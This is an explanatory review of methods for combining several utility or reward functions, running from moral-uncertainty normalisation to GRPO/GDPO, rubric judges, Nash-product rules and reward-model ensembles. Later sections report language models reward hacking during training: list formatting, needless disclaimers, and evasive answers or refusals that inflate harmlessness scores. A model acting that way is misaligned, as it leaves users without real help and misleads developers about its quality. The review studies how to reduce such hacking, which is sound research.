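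Armstrong, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), drops the random plan. He asks whether an option that opens up twenty further choices should count as one or as twenty. He also objects that a random plan includes actions that no candidate function would favour. The random dictator method avoids both problems because its lottery includes only plans that are best for some function.

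In the example, however, the result depends on how a tie is broken. Q and R are equally good for V, so "doing whatever is best for V" could mean either. If it means Q, P and Q get equal totals. If it means R, Q wins with 11.4 against 10 for P. An agent that uses this method needs a tie-breaking rule from outside V.

The lottery sets only the scales. The agent still maximises the rescaled sum, so it can choose a compromise that the lottery would never pick. Suppose ten equally likely functions each give 1 to a different top option, 0.5 to one shared option and 0 to everything else. The lottery always picks one function's top option. But all ten functions get the same scale, so the agent chooses the shared option, which has a raw total of 5, against 1 for any top option.

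### Irrelevant detail, reversal and double counting

Armstrong worked with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord to find a principled method, and he reports that none was clearly better than the others in every way. Every method that rescales each function separately can reward misreporting, and adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can change its choice among the rest, though these methods differ on other tests.

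| Method | Ignores duplicate options | Ignores irrelevant detail | Same scale for U and −U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-max | No | Yes | No |
| Variance | No | No | Yes |
| Mean difference | No | No | Yes |
| Random dictator | Yes | Yes | No |

Irrelevant detail can change how variance normalisation weights two functions. Suppose a robot will find itself in either a kitchen or a garage, with equal probability, and will then take one of two actions. U gives 1 point for the right action in the kitchen, and V gives 1 point for the right action in the garage. Across the robot's possible policies, each function has a standard deviation of 0.25. Now suppose the garage door may be red or blue, with equal probability. Neither function depends on the colour, but the robot sees it before acting, so a policy can prescribe a different action for each colour. Policies that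 do so average half a point in the garage, which lowers V's standard deviation to about 0.18. Variance normalisation then scales V up by an extra 41%. With a hundred equally likely colours, it would scale V up by an extra factor of ten.

The best, worst and average policies score the same as before, so min-max and mean-max don't change. Armstrong considers the failure of variance and mean difference a big worry, because the world is full of details like the colour of the ink in a proposal. An agent that uses variance or mean difference can't leave such details out of its model.

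The reversal test compares a function with its negative. For V in the four-plan example, the best score is 0.3 above the average and the worst is 0.7 below it, so the best score for −V is 0.7 above its average. Mean-max therefore stretches V more than twice as much as it stretches −V. In general, it favours functions on which most options are nearly ideal and a few are terrible over functions on which most options are poor and a few are wonderful. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see no reason to treat the two kinds differently, so they reject mean-max.

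Armstrong defends mean-max by arguing that the job of an agent with one utility function is to move the world from a random outcome to the best one, so the worst outcome has no obvious relevance. Including the worst outcome also seems dangerous, because if threats of disaster can affect how much weight a function gets, the agent may be open to extortion. This is a good argument against using the minimum, but it doesn't justify magnifying the small remaining gains of a function that a random plan nearly satisfies. Armstrong finds min-max conceptually doubtful, yet it passes every test in the table.

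The random dictator method has another fault, which Armstrong describes as double counting. Suppose U has 90% probability, V has 10%, and each has a different favourite plan. The lottery picks U's favourite nine times out of ten, so its expected value falls below U's maximum by a tenth of the gap between the two plans, and below V's maximum by nine-tenths. Dividing each function by its shortfall scales U up nine times as much as V. The agent then multiplies by the probabilities, which favour U by another factor of nine, so U ends up with 81 times the influence of V. With ten equally likely functions, nine that agree have the same 81 to 1 advantage over the tenth. Armstrong looked for a fix, but the obvious ones made the combined function jump when probabilities changed slightly, and he was unsure how much the problem matters.

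### The argument for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues begin their case by attacking min-max. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist theory that classes every action as permitted or forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and she could save her family with a lie, which the absolutist theory forbids. Min-max sets the gap between permitted and forbidden equal to utilitarianism's entire range. Saving a family of four covers only 4 parts in 20 billion of that range, so under min-max Sophie shouldn't lie even if her confidence in absolutism is 0.000001%.

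Min-max fails here because it ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose an absolutist function gives 0 to half of a hundred options and 1 to the other half, for a standard deviation of 0.5. Another function gives one option 0, one option 1 and the other 98 almost exactly 0.5, for a standard deviation of about 0.07. Min-max leaves both functions unchanged, while variance normalization stretches the second seven times as much as the first, so ordinary differences on it count for more. How much this helps Sophie depends on her prior. If she gives little probability to options that affect billions of lives, utilitarianism has a small standard deviation and her family counts for more.

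The more general argument for equalizing variance rests on two formal accounts of influence. In the geometric account, a flat function, which scores all options equally, has no influence, so a function's influence is measured by its distance from the nearest flat function. If a function scores two options 3 and 4, the nearest flat function scores both 3.5, and the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. If a second function scores them −4 and 1, the nearest flat function scores both −1.5, and the distance is about 3.54. The second distance is five times the first, so giving the functions equal influence requires shrinking the second to a fifth of its size relative to the first. For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so functions with equal distances have equal variances.

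However, this argument depends on measuring distance with Pythagoras's theorem. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the same argument supports equalising the average distance from the median option. If it is the largest single difference, the argument supports min-max. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the Pythagorean distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit it isn't obviously correct.

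Their other account uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose the agent spreads its confidence over many functions in some unknown way, then adds a tiny amount p to its confidence in U. This can reverse the ranking of two options a and b only if their totals were already closer than about p × |U(a) − U(b)|. The chance that they were this close is proportional to |U(a) − U(b)|. Averaged over pairs of options, U's chance of being decisive is therefore proportional to its mean difference, and equalising this chance across functions gives the mean-difference method.

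But changing a decision matters more when a million deaths are at stake than when a pinprick is. If extra confidence in U changes the decision from b to a, the gain according to U is U(a) − U(b). Multiplying this gain by the chance of the change gives (U(a) − U(b))², and the average of this over pairs is proportional to the variance. So if equal say means that a little extra confidence brings each function the same expected gain, equalising variance is the only method that achieves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance because it is the only method that both accounts support, and because they think it follows from the most natural assumptions in each.

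The voting argument treats the options symmetrically and assumes that almost nothing is known about the agent's other functions, though a real agent usually knows what they are. In the four-plan example, the choice is always between P and Q, yet the variance depends just as much on S. The argument is more convincing as a reason to choose scales this way in advance than as a guarantee of equal influence in any particular decision. Armstrong mentions a related advantage of normalizing by variance, which is that under some conditions it discourages misreporting by someone who doesn't know the other functions.

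### One scale for every decision

An agent can rescale its functions separately for each decision, or once for all the decisions it might face. *Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) gives a case that shows why rescaling for each decision is tempting. Someone with equal confidence in average and total utilitarianism chooses between N people at well-being 100, 10N people at 99 and 1,000N people at 1. The middle option reaches 99% of the best available score on both theories, so it looks like the right compromise for any N.

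No fixed exchange rate between average and total well-being picks the middle option for every N. Suppose one unit of average well-being is worth M units of total well-being. The middle option beats the small population only if M is below 890N, and it beats the large population only if M is above about 0.1N. M must therefore be below 890 when N is 1 and above 1,020 when N is 10,000. Applying min-max separately to each decision picks the middle option every time.

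This flexibility can make the agent's choices inconsistent. Suppose that an agent has 40% confidence in a theory that ranks three options Z, Y, X from best to worst, 30% in one that ranks them X, Z, Y, and 30% in one that ranks them Y, X, Z. When only two options are available, every method that rescales one function at a time reduces to adding up the confidence behind each option, because each theory has just a better option and a worse one. The agent picks Y over X with 70% of the confidence, Z over Y with 70%, and X over Z with 60%. These choices form a cycle, which makes a money pump possible.

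Rescaling for each decision also makes every decision equally important to every theory. A choice about whether to tell a small lie may be trivial for a utilitarian and grave for a follower of Kant, but the method treats the stakes as equal for both. For these reasons Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a single scale for all decisions. They concede it is much harder to use, since the agent has to know roughly where an option falls among all the options it might ever face. They offer it as a standard of what is correct and leave open how an agent should apply it.

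A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a simpler method, rescaling the functions so that one extra dollar has the same value under each. Most decisions concern small changes, so it seems odd to base the scale on remote utopias and dystopias. The reply was that the value of a dollar reflects only local conditions, and two nearly identical functions could get very different weights. A function that doesn't depend on money would also get an enormous weight. The commenter hoped to avoid this by replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the agent owns.

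The commenter then found a worse flaw. Suppose each of two functions equals the logarithm of the money spent on it, so an extra dollar is worth less the more the agent already spends on that function. Equalising the value of a dollar then gives more weight to the function that already gets more money. If the probabilities are 60% and 40% and the agent starts with an even split, it moves to 60/40. Rescaling at the new split moves it to about 69/31, then 77/23, and eventually the less probable function gets nothing. With equal probabilities, the agent keeps whatever split it started with, even 99 to 1. The commenter still thought the proposal was sensible for learning what somebody values, but not for dividing resources between moral theories.

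### Standardising rewards in training

Another comment on the post gives a practical reason to use variance. An agent usually can't search all possible policies for the best and worst, but it can estimate a variance from a sample. GRPO, a method for training language models, does this when it scores a sample of responses and divides the scores by their standard deviation.

GRPO does this after adding the rewards, which is why totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2 (±0.71 with the sample standard deviation), even if a total of 2 means that a response earned two rewards instead of one. *GDPO* reverses the order of the steps. It standardises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

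advantage = w₁ × (standardised reward 1) + w₂ × (standardised reward 2)

The 0 and 1 pair still gets ±0.71, but the 0 and 2 pair now gets ±1.41. A final step standardises the advantages over the whole batch of prompts, so their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards.

Responses can also earn equal totals for different achievements. The summary in *GDPO*'s conference listing mentions one response that is accurate but long and another that is short but wrong. Suppose a group of four contains one accurate long response, two short wrong ones, and one that is long and wrong. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO treats the first three alike. Standardising each reward separately gives the accurate response +0.63 and the short ones +0.37 each, because accuracy is rarer in this group. But if every response earns exactly one of the two rewards, the standardised scores cancel when the weights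 are equal, and training gets no signal under either method. *GDPO* presents one such group of three responses as a success, but the separate scores, though nonzero, sum to zero for each response.

Separate standardisation did moderately better in the experiments. In a tool-calling task with rewards for correctness and format, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% average accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. Its formatting was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also separates the 0 and 1 pair from the 0 and 2 pair, but the model trained that way never learned the format.

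On mathematics problems, the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.8% on the AIME competition problems, and more than 90% of its answers were too long. GDPO shortened the answers and left the score almost unchanged at 29.4%, while GRPO lowered it to 23.1% and left more answers over the limit. On some other benchmarks with larger models, GRPO was ahead by up to a percentage point. In coding with three rewards, pass rates were about equal, and GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

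GDPO is a form of variance normalisation applied separately to each prompt, so it ignores differences in stakes between prompts. If all responses to one prompt have correctness scores between 2.9 and 3, GDPO scales up these small differences until they count as much as differences across the full range from −3 to 3. The scale also depends on the model's current behaviour. If 15 of 16 responses have the right format, the one failure gets a format advantage of −3.75 and each success gets +0.25.

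Equal spread doesn't make rewards equally easy to earn, either. In the mathematics runs, models under both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, and only at 0.25 did models clearly keep to the length limit less strictly. Standardising each reward separately has also failed to prevent reward hacking in tests, because it changes the size of each reward but not what the reward measures.

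### Equal gains can make rankings worse

Developers also combine many rewards when they grade open-ended writing. A language model, called the judge, scores a response on each criterion in a list called a rubric, and the average score becomes the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that satisfy it minus the average score of responses that don't. With K equally weighted criteria, satisfying one raises the expected reward by its gain divided by K. The gains differ because the judge is more decisive about some criteria than others. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the gains averaged about 22 on one dataset, with a standard deviation of about 9.

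Rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues shifted and stretched each criterion to make its gain 1, even though they used the correct labels, which developers would not normally have. They counted a group of responses as correctly ranked if responses that satisfied more criteria always got higher rewards. The share of correctly ranked groups fell from 75.3% to 70.3% for Mistral-7B on that dataset. It fell from 37.0% to 22.0% for Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge, on a harder dataset labeled by a model instead of humans.

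To explain this, they split the difference in reward between two responses into three parts:

difference = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

The base signal is what the difference would be if all criteria had the average gain. The gain imbalance is positive if the better response satisfies the high-gain criteria and negative if the worse one does. The residual is the judge's noise. Mistral-7B ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the imbalance was positive and 86% when it was negative. Equalising the gains removes the imbalance but magnifies the noise. If one criterion has a gain of 20, another has a gain of 2, and noise shifts the judge's scores on both by about 1, then after rescaling, the noise on the second criterion counts ten times as much as the noise on the first.

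This warning applies to any method that divides by a measure of spread. A judge's scores, unlike moral theories, contain measurement noise, and a criterion with a small spread may be one that the judge can hardly assess. Rescaling it to have an equal say would then give the judge's guesses more influence.

Fan and colleagues instead limit how much any one criterion can contribute. Their method sorts the scores in a group into a low cluster and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one. Training Mistral-7B with GRPO on these clipped scores raised its mark on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, while training on the raw scores raised it to 45.8. In the ranking tests, clipping put 1,007 of 1,964 groups in the right order, compared with 961 for the raw scores. Clipping only the high scores got 1,004 right, so nearly all of the improvement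 in ranking came from preventing one very high score from outweighing several smaller ones.

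## Favour the objective that is doing worst

A weighted sum values a gain of 0.1 in a utility function equally whether that function already scores 0.1 or 0.9. Many people think this is wrong, because water matters more to an animal dying of thirst than to one that has just drunk. A rule can reflect this difference by making each gain count for less as the function's score rises.

People support such rules for two reasons. Some think the scores overstate the value of high levels. For example, if the utility of money is its logarithm, an agent that adds up dollars should take logarithms first, which is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. Others think a badly served function deserves priority even when the scores measure utility correctly. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, favoured whatever is best for the worst-off member of a group. This view conflicts with Harsanyi's premises.

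### From the sum to maximin

A single formula covers the plain sum, maximin and everything between them. For positive scores u, the agent maximises

Σ u^(1−α) ÷ (1−α), or Σ log u if α = 1

The parameter α is zero or more and sets how strongly the rule favours functions with low scores. A small gain to a function at level u is weighted by 1 ÷ u^α. With α = 0, every gain counts equally, so the rule is a plain sum. With α = 1, a gain at 0.1 counts nine times as much as a gain at 0.9, and with α = 2, 81 times as much. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin.

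Adding the logarithms of the scores ranks options the same way as multiplying the scores, so α = 1 gives the Nash product. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) cites a result that any rule satisfying six desirable axioms belongs to this family. The axioms do not determine α, much as Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. Some papers number the family differently. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a parameter value of 1 gives the sum, 0 gives the Nash product and minus infinity gives maximin.

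The table applies the family to the four plans' 0-to-1 scores. Each entry is the score that an equally good plan would have if it scored the same on both utility functions.

| Plan | Scores | α = 0 (sum) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (Nash product) | α = 2 | α = 10 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
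| C | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C wins until α reaches about 1.58, and B wins from there on. B lies in the dent, so no weighting of the plain sum selects it, but a curved rule can.

The gamble with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C still has better expected scores than B. If the agent averages each score across outcomes and then multiplies the averages, it takes the gamble, because 0.6 × 0.533 = 0.32 beats B's 0.30. If it multiplies the scores within each outcome and then averages, the gamble is worth only ⅔ × 0.32 = 0.21, so it chooses B. Language-model training normally multiplies first, because each response gets its own score. An agent that averages first breaks the independence axiom, and after a coin flip it may want to flip again.

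### The Nash product and its baseline

Changing a function's units does not change which plan the Nash product picks. On the raw numbers of the four-plan example, B scores 60 × 5 = 300, C scores 40 × 8 = 320, and A and D score 0. Multiplying the second function by thirty changes these to 9,000, 9,600 and 0, so C still wins. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this property as one reason for preferring the Nash product. With the rest of the family, rescaling can change the choice. For example, with α = 2, the agent picks C on the raw numbers but B on the rescaled ones.

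The product also heavily penalises neglecting one objective. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language-model assistants, combines the user's and the model's welfare by taking the square root of their product, so the total is zero if either side gets nothing. This conflicts with another of the method's requirements, that the total must rise whenever one side gains and the other doesn't lose. For example, Plan A, at (1, 0), gets the same product as an outcome at (0, 0).

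In exchange for dropping the units, the Nash product needs a zero point. It comes from the theory of bargaining, where, as Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, explain, each party has a fallback utility that it receives if the parties reach no agreement. The rule multiplies the gains over these fallbacks:

(U − baseline of U) × (V − baseline of V)

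Different baselines can make any of the four plans win.

| Baseline | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0 | C |
| (0.2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | below baseline | B |
| (0, −1) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0 | A |
| (−3, 0) | 0 | 1.80 | 2.72 | 3.00 | D |

Raising the first function's baseline to 0.2 helps that function, because C now gives it a gain of only 0.2. Lowering the second function's baseline to −1 hurts the second function, because even A, its worst plan, now counts as a gain of 1, so the rule can maximize the first function. In a negotiation between people, this rule gives a better deal to someone who can credibly threaten to make the other side miserable if talks fail.

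When people bargain, their fallback is whatever happens if they don't agree. It's much less clear what the fallback would be for accuracy and readability. A developer could use the current model's scores or the lowest scores on record, and the choice may decide the outcome. The Nash product needs such a fallback score as the zero for each function, which a sum doesn't, but it avoids the sum's need for a common unit. Rules with other positive values of α need both the zeros and a common unit.

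### Which compromise people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked US adults to choose the best compromise among three health proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum of savings (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

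When the two rules disagreed, participants mostly chose the proposal favoured by the Nash product. Without charts, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, 145 to 165 answers matched the product, even when the chart displayed the sum as an area. Participants also preferred the product's choice to those of maximin and of a sum with a penalty for inequality. The answers without charts are less reliable, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 answers picked it, and guessing would produce about 44.

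The two rules usually agree, though how often depends on the numbers involved. Moore and colleagues found that the rules disagreed in 17% of scenarios with randomly chosen outcomes. The rules disagreed less often in a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas (1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%) and in two other datasets (about 1% or less).

The study is good evidence against choosing the best compromise by adding up dollars or minutes, but weaker evidence against adding up utilities. Participants saw amounts of money, time and years of life, and most people think the first $50 matters more than the second. Someone who adds up the logarithms of the amounts will choose the same option as someone who maximises the Nash product. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether people reject adding up utilities or merely think that money has diminishing value.

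### Why curvature might reduce reward hacking

A trained model often hacks a reward by pushing the score far beyond the range where it measures anything useful. If the rewards are simply added together, doing this keeps raising the total. If each reward has diminishing returns, a model that already scores well on one gains little by pushing it further and more by improving another. Supporters of this approach therefore expect the model to push less hard on each imperfect measure.

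Soft maximin is an early version of this idea. One form of it transforms each score x and adds the results:

log(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

A score of 3 becomes about 1.4, and a score of −3 becomes about −19. Low scores dominate, but high scores still affect the result, unlike under strict maximin.

The developers of soft maximin tested it on simple agents in small grid worlds. In a world where the agent carried breakable bottles that it could drop, soft maximin made fewer errors during learning than a rule that puts safety first up to a threshold, though both ended at the same level. It did badly in a world where the agent had to push a box out of the way. In another world, an agent that maximised a plain sum of its rewards settled on collecting only food or only drink, while agents with curved rewards collected both. These experiments measured balance and side effects.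 The developers supposed that soft maximin would also relieve the pressure on faulty measures, but left that question to later work.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested it more directly in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. For each property, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, a reward model estimates the probability that people would prefer a response to a reference response. Their method adds the logarithms of these probabilities. The sum is the logarithm of the probabilities' product, which is a Nash product. If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the response is good on every property.

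Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. At the paper's standard setting, training on the raw reward multiplies the likelihood of the second response relative to the first by ten. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. The transformation also favours balance across objectives. A response with a 90% chance on each of two objectives ties with one at 45% and 99% when the raw rewards are added, but adding the transformed rewards favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

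In training runs with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed reward produced better results than the raw one at every distance from the starting model. Models trained on the raw reward learned shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a doctor or lawyer, and the transformation substantially reduced both. The evaluations relied on PaLM 2 and a larger reward model that was not used in training. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preference data as the original, so the two may share some errors. Even so, this is the best evidence here that diminishing returns reduce hacking.

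Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, found no clear advantage in favouring the worst-performing objective. He trained the small model GPT-2-medium on twelve rewards for qualities such as factuality and conciseness, and combined them in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum and the Nash product. According to GPT-4 Turbo, all seven did better than training on a single general reward, but the differences among them were indistinguishable from noise. One possible reason is that some of the rewards were fairly strongly correlated, and the rules choose differently only when rewards conflict.

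Describing diminishing returns to a model isn't enough to make it respect them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, divide up to ten units per step between two goals. The reward for each goal grew with the logarithm of its total, and a separate penalty discouraged imbalance. The models often behaved sensibly for many steps and then drifted into maximising one goal. Balanced behaviour would have earned more, so this wasn't reward hacking. The models received the rewards only as text and did not train on them, so the experiment doesn't test what training on rewards with diminishing returns would do.

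A related idea can be applied within a single reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that values a reasoning step by the lowest reward among the steps still to come, instead of the sum of their rewards, and reports that this substantially reduced reward hacking.

### The Inada reward transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their transformation from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe utility. More bread is always better, but each extra piece adds less, and the first crumbs are enormously valuable to someone who is starving. For a reward r, the transformed reward is

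((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) ÷ (1−γ) if r is above τ

β × (r − τ) otherwise

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score. Below the threshold, the penalty β sets how steeply the transformed reward falls. Above it, the curvature γ sets how quickly extra reward loses value. When γ = 1, the part above the threshold becomes log(r − τ + 1). Setting β = 1, γ = 0 and τ = 0 leaves the reward unchanged.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and also built two reward models from it, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, added the unchanged helpfulness reward, and compared training on this total with training on the plain sum of the two rewards. They searched over several settings and chose τ = 0, β = 2 and γ = 1, which turn a harmlessness reward of 3 into 1.4 and a reward of −3 into −6.

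Another language model, Gemma 2 27B, judged the answers. Excluding ties, it chose the transformed model's answers in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. It declared a tie in 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the transformed model won about 34% of the total and lost about 11%. The paper then removed the penalty and the curvature in turn.

| Version | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
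|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Without the extra penalty (β = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| Without the curvature (γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

Removing the curvature lowered harmlessness and raised helpfulness, leaving the average of the two win rates almost unchanged. Removing the extra penalty made the model much less helpful, because it started to avoid answering questions. The threshold was set to 0, where it has no effect of its own, so there was nothing to remove.

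These results give little support to the idea that diminishing returns prevent hacking. Most of the benefit seems to come from punishing bad scores more heavily. The paper lists evasive statements among the ways the plain-sum model inflated its harmlessness reward, yet the version with only the curvature was extremely evasive. The paper gives examples where the plain-sum model adds smiley faces and irrelevant medical disclaimers and the transformed model doesn't, but it doesn't report how often this happens.

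The win rates are also noisy. Three settings in the search have β = 1 and γ = 0 with a threshold other than 0. With these values, the formula only shifts every harmlessness reward by a constant, which shouldn't change which policy is best. Yet their win rates against the plain sum ranged from 47% to 67%. The collapse in helpfulness to 7% is well outside that range, but the differences between the full version and the one without curvature could easily be noise.

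### When one function is hard to please

Under maximin, a single function can determine every choice. If one option scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.10) on three functions and another scores (0.2, 0.2, 0.11), maximin picks the second, giving up 0.7 on each of the first two functions to gain 0.01 on the third. If the third function never rises much above 0.1, it will determine nearly every choice. With many objectives, almost any action may make at least one worse, so the agent may end up doing nothing. Maximin is also a poor training signal, because improving any reward except the lowest leaves the score unchanged.

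Supporters can reply that a softer rule avoids most of this. The Nash product is 0.081 for the first option and 0.0044 for the second, and the family switches to the second only when α reaches about 4. The soft maximin proposal also suggests that an agent ask a person for help when the curved rule vetoes what a plain sum would choose and leaves no other usable plan. The designer sometimes wants a veto, for example if the third function measures the risk of killing someone. Taking the minimum also has a different justification when the scores are several estimates of the same reward, because a low estimate may reveal an error in the others.

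A second objection is that curvature brings back the problem of choosing a scale. Under the chosen Inada settings, a reward of −3 counts about four times as much as a reward of 3. If the reward model used numbers ten times as large, the same two responses would score −60 and 3.4 after the transformation, a ratio of more than seventeen. The zero point matters too. Moving the Inada threshold from 0 to 5 cut the helpfulness win rate from 52% to 9%. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, training went worse than with the raw reward. Their reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so a score of zero can mean something different for each prompt.

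Their solution was to set a separate reference score for each prompt. For harmlessness they used the score of a stock refusal, and for helpfulness a score that about 15% of the starting model's responses would beat. This gives the zero point a meaning, and turning scores into probabilities gives them a common unit. But someone still has to choose the references, which affect the balance between the objectives much as weights do. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that reward level off sooner, which shifts training towards harmlessness.

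## Lower the score when reward estimates disagree

Taking the minimum is easier to defend when the functions are several estimates of one reward. If nine reward models give a response a high score and a tenth gives it a low one, the agent isn't neglecting anyone, but it has to decide how much to lower the response's score because of the disagreement.

Reward models disagree even when developers train them identically. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to one response that correctly said who created Superman.

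### What averaging leaves to exploit

Suppose ten reward models all give a decent response a score of 1. Nine of them give a bad response 0, but the tenth mistakenly gives it 15. The bad response has the higher average, 1.5, so an agent that averages the scores picks it. Few responses would trigger such a large error, but an agent that searches thousands of responses for the highest score is likely to find one.

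If an agent had accurate probabilities for the true reward, its best policy would be to maximise the probability-weighted average, with no penalty for disagreement. But the raw scores of a few reward models are not accurate probabilities. The response with the highest average score tends to be one that the models overrate, much as the winner of an auction tends to be a bidder who overestimated the item's value.

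Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_k of k reward models:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) ÷ k
- Minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- Variance penalty: mean − λ × variance, where the variance is taken across the models and λ sets the size of the penalty

In the example, the decent response has a minimum score of 1 and the bad response has a minimum of 0, so taking the minimum selects the decent one. The bad response's scores have a variance of 20.25, so the variance penalty also rejects it if λ is above about 0.025. In general, the minimum can't overrate a response unless every model does.

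A reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, so all its scores for one prompt may be too high by the same constant. The constant raises every response's mean equally, so it doesn't change their ranking by mean. But it can affect the two cautious rules by changing which response has the highest minimum or the lowest variance. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a term to the training of each reward model that pulls its scores towards zero.

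### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that contains all three rules. Imagine an adversary who wants a response to score as low as possible and can shift weight from one reward model to another. The agent gives model i the weight p_i, which is 1/k in an ordinary ensemble, and the adversary changes this to q_i. The change costs the adversary β × Σ q_i log(q_i ÷ p_i). The sum in this expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero if the adversary changes nothing. The response's cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

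minimum over q of Σ q_i r_i + β Σ q_i log(q_i ÷ p_i)

At the lowest total, moving a little more weight between two models must make no difference. This requires r_i + β log(q_i ÷ p_i) to have the same value for every model, so the adversary's weights must be

q_i = p_i × exp(−r_i/β) ÷ C

where C is the average of exp(−r/β) under the agent's own weights, which makes the new weights add up to 1. Substituting these weights back in shows that the common value is −β log C. The total is an average of this one value, so it equals

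−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps the adversary from moving them, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. For fairly large β, the formula is close to mean − variance ÷ (2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The two are equal if the estimates follow a normal distribution.

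Suppose eight of ten models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact formula | Variance shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 20% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −1.60 | −3.92 |
| Near 0 | 100% | −2.00 | no lower limit |

At β = 0.25 the adversary moves almost all the weight to the two low scores. The result stays above −2 only because the penalty for moving the weight adds 0.25 × log 5, or about 0.40. The shortcut gives −3.92, which is lower than any model's score, so no weighting of the ten models could produce it.

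The shortcut can also lower a response's result when one model scores it higher. If all ten models give a response 2, the variance is zero and the result is 2. If one model then raises its score to 12, the mean rises to 3 but the variance rises to 9, and with λ = 0.5 the result drops to −1.5. The exact formula with the matching β of 1 rises slightly, to 2.11. Treating a score of 12 as a sign of trouble could justify the drop, but the rule would then be a way to detect faulty models rather than to score the response cautiously.

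Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. With an ensemble of five, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

A developer still has to choose β, which sets how much caution to apply. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the strength of the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point during training, so there is one fewer setting to tune. They grant that the two numbers have different roles. A developer might keep a model close to its starting point to preserve its other abilities, however much they trust the reward models.

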